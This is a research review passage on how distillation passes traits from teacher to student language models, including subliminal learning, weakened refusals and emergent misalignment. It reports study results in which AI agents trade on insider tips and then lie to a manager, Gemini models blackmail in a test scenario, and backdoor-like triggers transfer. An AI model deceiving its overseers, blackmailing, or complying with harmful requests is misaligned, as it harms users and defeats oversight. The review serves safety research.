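| Student | Before | SFT | SFT, then on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

The score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. Suppose an answer should contain ten correct claims. A model that makes ten claims, six of them correct, scores 60. It would score about 71 if it dropped three of the four wrong claims, and 0 if it declined to answer. That is why a method that trained Qwen3-4B to abstain from whole questions scored only 37.9.

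A better-informed teacher may help here. When the student writes a false year and then labels that step, the teacher scores the label. If the teacher detects that the year is wrong, it can score "unreliable" higher, and the student learns something about its own errors. In mathematics, teachers had often recognised mistakes that they would otherwise have continued, and reliability labels depend on the same ability. But Luo and colleagues don't report results for a student given the same extra training on the stronger teacher's written answers, so some or all of the final gain may come from the teacher or the additional 3,000 prompts.

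### Honesty from a smaller supervisor

A teacher can discourage deception without knowing more than its student. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Collude* with a simulated investment firm. A model managing the firm's portfolio receives a secret tip about a merger, decides whether to trade on it, and reports its reasons to a manager. The manager then asks directly whether the model knew about the merger beforehand. Some runs used a single agent and others a team of three.

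The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model in each of three families on general examples of honest behaviour, none of which involved insider trading, and used it as the supervisor in each family. They fine-tuned each student on the same examples, then applied on-policy distillation with reverse KL, using the supervisor's probabilities. Four of the seven students were larger than their supervisor. The largest had 70 billion parameters, while its supervisor had 8 billion.

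Before training, single agents traded on the tip, hid the reason and kept up the deception under questioning in 31% of runs. The rate fell to 16% after fine-tuning and 6% after distillation. For teams, the rates were 62%, 30% and 15%. The students lost little ability, scoring at most 3.2 points lower on any of three general tests.

Fine-tuning helped mostly by making teams less likely to trade on the tip, rather than by making their reports more honest. Teams traded on the tip in 68% of runs before fine-tuning and 37% after. Among runs with such a trade, the share with persistent deception fell only from about 91% to 81%. An agent that doesn't trade on a secret tip has nothing to hide, so these results are weaker evidence of whether a model will admit to something it has already done.

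The distillation stage may also have helped partly because it was extra training. The researchers used only the prompts from the honesty examples they had set aside for this stage, although each example included a written honest answer. They could have compared distillation with off-policy training by fine-tuning another copy of each student on those answers. Distillation also did not help in every setting. For teams of Llama 3.1 8B agents working in sequence under a high risk of detection, persistent deception rose from 12% to 14%.

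A small supervisor could work here because the secret tip was in the prompt given to both models, so the supervisor only had to favour disclosing it. The same supervisor might work poorly for training a model to admit ignorance, since it could teach a larger student to express doubt about questions the student can answer correctly.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users against the evidence, can pass to a student through answers that seem unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a student to favour one answer over another. The preferred answers came from one model and the rejected answers from another. The 15 students tended to be more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers.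 All the students learned from contrasts between ready-made answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student would also pick up sycophancy from a teacher that scores the student's own text.

The closest comparison of on-policy training and SFT is the consistency training by Han and colleagues, in which on-policy training reduced sycophancy more. The teacher helped because its prompt, unlike the student's, left out the user's suggested answer. The experiment tested how to remove sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether a sycophantic teacher passes it on. Testing that would require distilling the same sycophantic teacher into two copies of a student, one trained on the teacher's answers and the other on its own answers, with the same divergence and learning rate.

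## Teacher traits passed on without intent

A developer who distils a model to teach a student mathematics may also pass on unintended traits, such as a readiness to give dangerous advice. Deleting the bad answers from the training text often doesn't prevent this. On-policy distillation has the same weakness, because the teacher's scores can pass on a trait even when the student writes all the training text.

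### Preferences hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. The teacher's prompt tells it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
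3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining replies with SFT. Its prompt does not mention cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

Although the student trained only on numbers from its teacher, it sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, as the teacher does. Cloud and colleagues found that training on code and written reasoning could also pass on traits, and that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way.

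The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. In simplified form, suppose the original model has weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\Delta$ to them produces a cat-loving teacher. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to match the teacher's outputs on some text. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, so with a squared-error loss the student's first update is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of this update with $\Delta$ is

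$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the text is about. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers therefore can't move it away from the change that gave the teacher its preference for cats, and will usually move it in the same direction. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to cats, so the guarantee would not hold.

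*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single step of training. The theory also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but in the numbers experiment the trait comes only from an instruction in the teacher's prompt.

### The steering vector account

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation that covers prompted teachers. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when a program adds it to the model's activations, as the refusal direction does. The researchers measured how much the cat instruction shifted the teacher's activations $h$ on average:

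$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

They then measured how training on the numbers had shifted the student's activations, and found that the two shifts pointed in similar directions.

Interventions supported the idea that this vector carries the trait. When Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model with no cat instruction, that model's numbers passed the preference on. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

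Adding the cat vector makes a model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes every mention of cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student with the same weights can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes it favour cats. In another model, a vector that represents cats would change the numbers differently. For example, when Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

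This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, a preference passed more easily to a Qwen student if its vector also produced it directly in the original model (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name those animals, and none of those preferences transferred.

### When the effect disappears

Subliminal learning can depend on small details of the setup. Nief and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt. The best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies when tested with the same system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. The effect was also weak when LoRA added too few or too many weights, and it disappeared when they trained the full model. Blank and colleagues also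 found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it with full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters. They also tested the need for a shared starting model by comparing students of number-writing teachers with controls trained on trait-free numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students:

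| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore do not need to start from the same model, but transfer is much weaker when they do not. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

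Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and a teacher model with a preference for one animal scored the continuations using reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. The researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal or contained associated words. The student still acquired the preference, in fewer training steps than with SFT on numbers. A few hundred distinct passages, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

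Here the trait did not show in the text, but it may still have been present in the training signal. A teacher with a preference for bears may give "bear" a slightly higher probability in many sentences where the student never writes it, and a loss over the whole vocabulary includes that probability. In a related test with forward KL, which used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens, Tang and colleagues excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, and transfer fell sharply but did not stop. The remaining transfer must have come through other tokens, some of which may still have been related to bears.

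### Teachers with weakened refusals

A weakened tendency to refuse could pass from teacher to student in the same way as a favourite animal, and could do more harm. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measured how much of this weakness reaches a student. The researchers subtracted the refusal direction from two teachers' activations at five strengths. Each weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student that began as the same model trained on the answers with SFT. A control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts.

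The transfer ratio compares the student's rise in attack success rate (ASR) with the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that none of the weakness passed on, and 1 means that all of it did. The control students complied with 2% of harmful requests for Llama 2 and 6% for Qwen2.5. The table leaves out the weakest setting, which barely changed the teachers:

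| Model and measure | Strength 0.10 | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.20 | Strength 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, teacher's ASR | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 2, student's ASR | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 2, transfer ratio | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, teacher's ASR | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, student's ASR | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5, transfer ratio | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

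The Llama student stayed almost as safe as its control until the teacher complied with nearly everything, whereas the Qwen student became less safe at much milder settings. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's safety training was harder to disturb, but they did not test this.

This is clearer evidence of a teacher's influence than most studies of lost refusals provide, because it included control students with a safe teacher. Fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken refusals by itself, but it raised the control students' compliance by only one or two points. The steering vector account could explain the rest, since the weakened teachers differed from the originals by a single vector, which the students may have learned from ordinary answers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it had no teachers steered by a random vector of the same size. The answers may also have differed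 in visible ways, such as a more compliant tone, since the filter removed only repetitive or failed replies. All the students trained with a form of LoRA, so full fine-tuning might transfer less.

### Inherited traits in Gemini

Developers often try to remove an unwanted trait by deleting training examples that show it. An informal research update from Google DeepMind reports that this works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini models showed after SFT: expressing distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and committing blackmail in an artificial test scenario.

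To find the source of these traits, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and varied which model wrote the answers. Blackmail and doubts about the date appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Distress fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the answers, so it seems to have a different cause.

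The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Deleting these prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on either trait, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed both.

One possible reason is that deletion leaves the student with no guidance on how to behave in those situations, so it generalises from the teacher's other answers, which may contain milder versions of the trait. A substitute answer shows the student what to do instead. The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to role-play. If so, a filter for blackmail would miss the examples responsible.

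Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began from different weights. Tang and colleagues weakened that argument by finding some transfer between models with different starting weights. But the Gemini answers were ordinary text on thousands of subjects, and their meaning could have conveyed the traits. The experiment therefore gives little reason to suppose that a hidden signal also contributed.

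### A misaligned teacher under three kinds of training

The Gemini students and the students of the weakened teachers were all trained with SFT. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with both forms of distillation, using a much more harmful trait.

Askin and colleagues created the teachers through emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may also endorse extremist politics. They built 12 sets of harmful answers by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries), and trained each teacher on one set. The student was a copy of the original, aligned model.

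The students then trained on up to five responses to each of 240 harmless prompts on many different subjects. Off-policy distillation used forward KL over the whole vocabulary, while on-policy distillation used reverse KL on only the tokens the student had written.

An automated judge removed any teacher-written response that scored 60 or less out of 100 for alignment or coherence. In the final tests, a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

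One comparison covered four Llama 3.1 8B teachers, trained on advice or critique in medicine or sport. On questions of these kinds, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. Askin and colleagues repeated the training with mathematics problems in place of the broad prompts:

| Training | Misaligned answers, broad prompts | Misaligned answers, mathematics prompts |
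|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Off-policy distillation transferred slightly more than on-policy distillation here, but the order was not consistent. This table covers all 12 teachers and all 12 kinds of test question, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method:

| Model | Teacher | SFT | On-policy | Off-policy |
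|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |

The two forms of distillation were within about a point of each other in every model, and both passed on more misalignment than SFT did. SFT and off-policy distillation used the same teacher-written text, so the gap of 10 to 13 points between them comes from matching the teacher's full probabilities instead of single tokens.

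The on-policy and off-policy students trained on different text and with different divergences, so the effects of those two differences could have cancelled out. Askin and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the text. The original, aligned model wrote all the responses once, and the student then trained on them with the misaligned teacher's full probabilities and forward KL. The student picked up about as much misalignment as it did from teacher-written text. This suggests that who writes the text matters little for this trait, although the student did not write fresh responses during training.

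### Why filtering the text did not help

On-policy distillation could spread misalignment by strengthening the few harmful responses the student already produces. To test this, Askin and colleagues used the judge to remove such responses before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the rollouts. The filter barely changed the final misalignment rate. For Llama, the rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it, and the rates for the other two models also differed by less than a percentage point.

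A likely explanation is that the filter checks the student's words but not the teacher's scores, which can teach unsafe behaviour even when the text is safe. Suppose a user asks about a knee that still hurts after a week, and the student writes "See a doctor." The filter keeps this response because it is safe. But a teacher that gives reckless advice may assign "See" a low probability, and training then makes the student less likely to begin its answer that way.

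Mathematics offers fewer chances for this, because a misaligned teacher and an aligned one probably agree on most steps of a proof. Transfer was much lower with mathematics prompts, even though there were more than six times as many responses. But in one test, the student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time after off-policy distillation on reference solutions to 2,000 problems, even though neither model had written the solutions.

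Ordinary damage from fine-tuning can't easily explain that figure. The student began as an exact copy of the original model, so an unmodified teacher would have agreed with it at every token and the loss would have been zero. The misalignment therefore had to come from the differences between the misaligned teacher's probabilities and the original's. With SFT, the loss would not be zero even if the teacher were unmodified, so some of the rise on mathematics prompts may have come from the fine-tuning itself.

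The teacher also determined what kind of misalignment the student learned. Askin and colleagues trained Qwen students with a teacher that had learned to give bad medical tutoring, but used responses written by a model that had learned to write bad sports summaries. Across four kinds of question, the students gave misaligned answers 51.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the teacher wrote the responses itself. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 12.8%.

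### Reversing misalignment with an aligned teacher

The same procedure can also remove misalignment. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students on the 240 broad prompts, with the original, aligned model as the teacher. SFT, on-policy distillation and off-policy distillation all brought the students' misalignment close to the original model's level.

They then made the task harder by using 800 of the harmful responses that had misaligned each student in the first place. SFT on this text would have reinforced the harm. Instead, the students matched the aligned teacher's full probabilities at each position:

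| Student | Misaligned answers before | After, on broad prompts | After, on the harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A student can train on harmful text and become safer if a safe teacher supplies the targets. At each point in a reckless answer, the teacher gives more probability to safer words, and the student learns from those probabilities.

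Aligned teachers restored good behaviour almost completely, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. The student was also derived from the aligned teacher, so it may have needed only to undo a recent, narrow change. A developer without an aligned version of the same model might find it harder to restore good behaviour.

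The developer also has to notice the problem, but ordinary tests may not reveal it. Song and Zheng warn in their survey that behaviour a teacher shows only under a particular trigger can also transfer to the student.

### Why Spanish did not pass on

When Piskorz and colleagues used a teacher told to reason in Spanish, only the students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept to English. But when Askin and colleagues trained students by the same method, the students easily picked up the teacher's misalignment.

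The evidence from the Spanish test is also more limited. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its prompt contained a worked answer to each science question and an instruction to reason in Spanish. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and was given only the question. GPT-5 judged the language of 1,000 responses from each student, including answers to mathematics and medical questions. Piskorz and colleagues ran each configuration only once, though the pattern was clear at both learning rates.

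One hypothesis is that the teacher assigns high probability to English once the student has begun a response in it. If so, the choice of language depends mostly on the opening words, and a student that almost never starts in Spanish gives reverse KL very few Spanish openings to reinforce. Harmful advice may differ because it uses ordinary English words to which the student already assigns some probability.

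An invented example shows how large this difference could be. Suppose the student begins its reasoning with "First" 90% of the time and "Primero" 0.01% of the time, while the teacher gives them 5% and 90%. In a reply about the sore knee, suppose the student gives "see" (a doctor) 80% and "keep" (running) 10%, while a reckless teacher gives them 20% and 70%. If all other tokens count as one option, the gradients on the teacher's preferred words are:

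| Word | Student | Teacher | Forward-KL gradient | Reverse-KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primero | 0.0001 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.001 |
| keep | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 | −0.29 |

Forward KL pushes both words up strongly, while reverse KL pushes "keep" up about 240 times as hard as "Primero". The student may also face several such choices in one piece of advice, but it usually chooses a language only once.

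This can't fully explain every trait. Tang and colleagues' students acquired a favourite animal through on-policy reverse KL, although they would rarely have written the animal's name in the passages they trained on. The preference may have spread through many small changes to other words, helped by the weights that teacher and student shared. The misaligned teachers also shared their students' starting weights, while the Spanish-speaking teacher was a different model. Forward KL transmitted Spanish without shared weights, but reverse KL might have needed them.

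It may also matter whether the trait comes from the teacher's weights or its prompt. Misalignment was in the weights, whereas Spanish came from an instruction in the prompt, which the teacher may have followed less firmly after a long English prefix. Training may also have been too short. In the ErrOPD experiments, reverse KL sometimes only delayed a rare error, so the Spanish habit might have appeared after more than the usual 150 updates. With on-policy transfer, Llama's misalignment rate rose from 34.8% after one pass through the prompts to 42.2% after three.

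Researchers could separate some of these explanations by fine-tuning a copy of the student to reason in Spanish, then using it as the teacher while the original student trains on its own text with reverse KL. If the student began reasoning in Spanish, the shared starting weights or the trait's place in the teacher's weights would probably explain the difference. If it kept reasoning in English even after much longer training, the rarity of Spanish openings would better explain the result.
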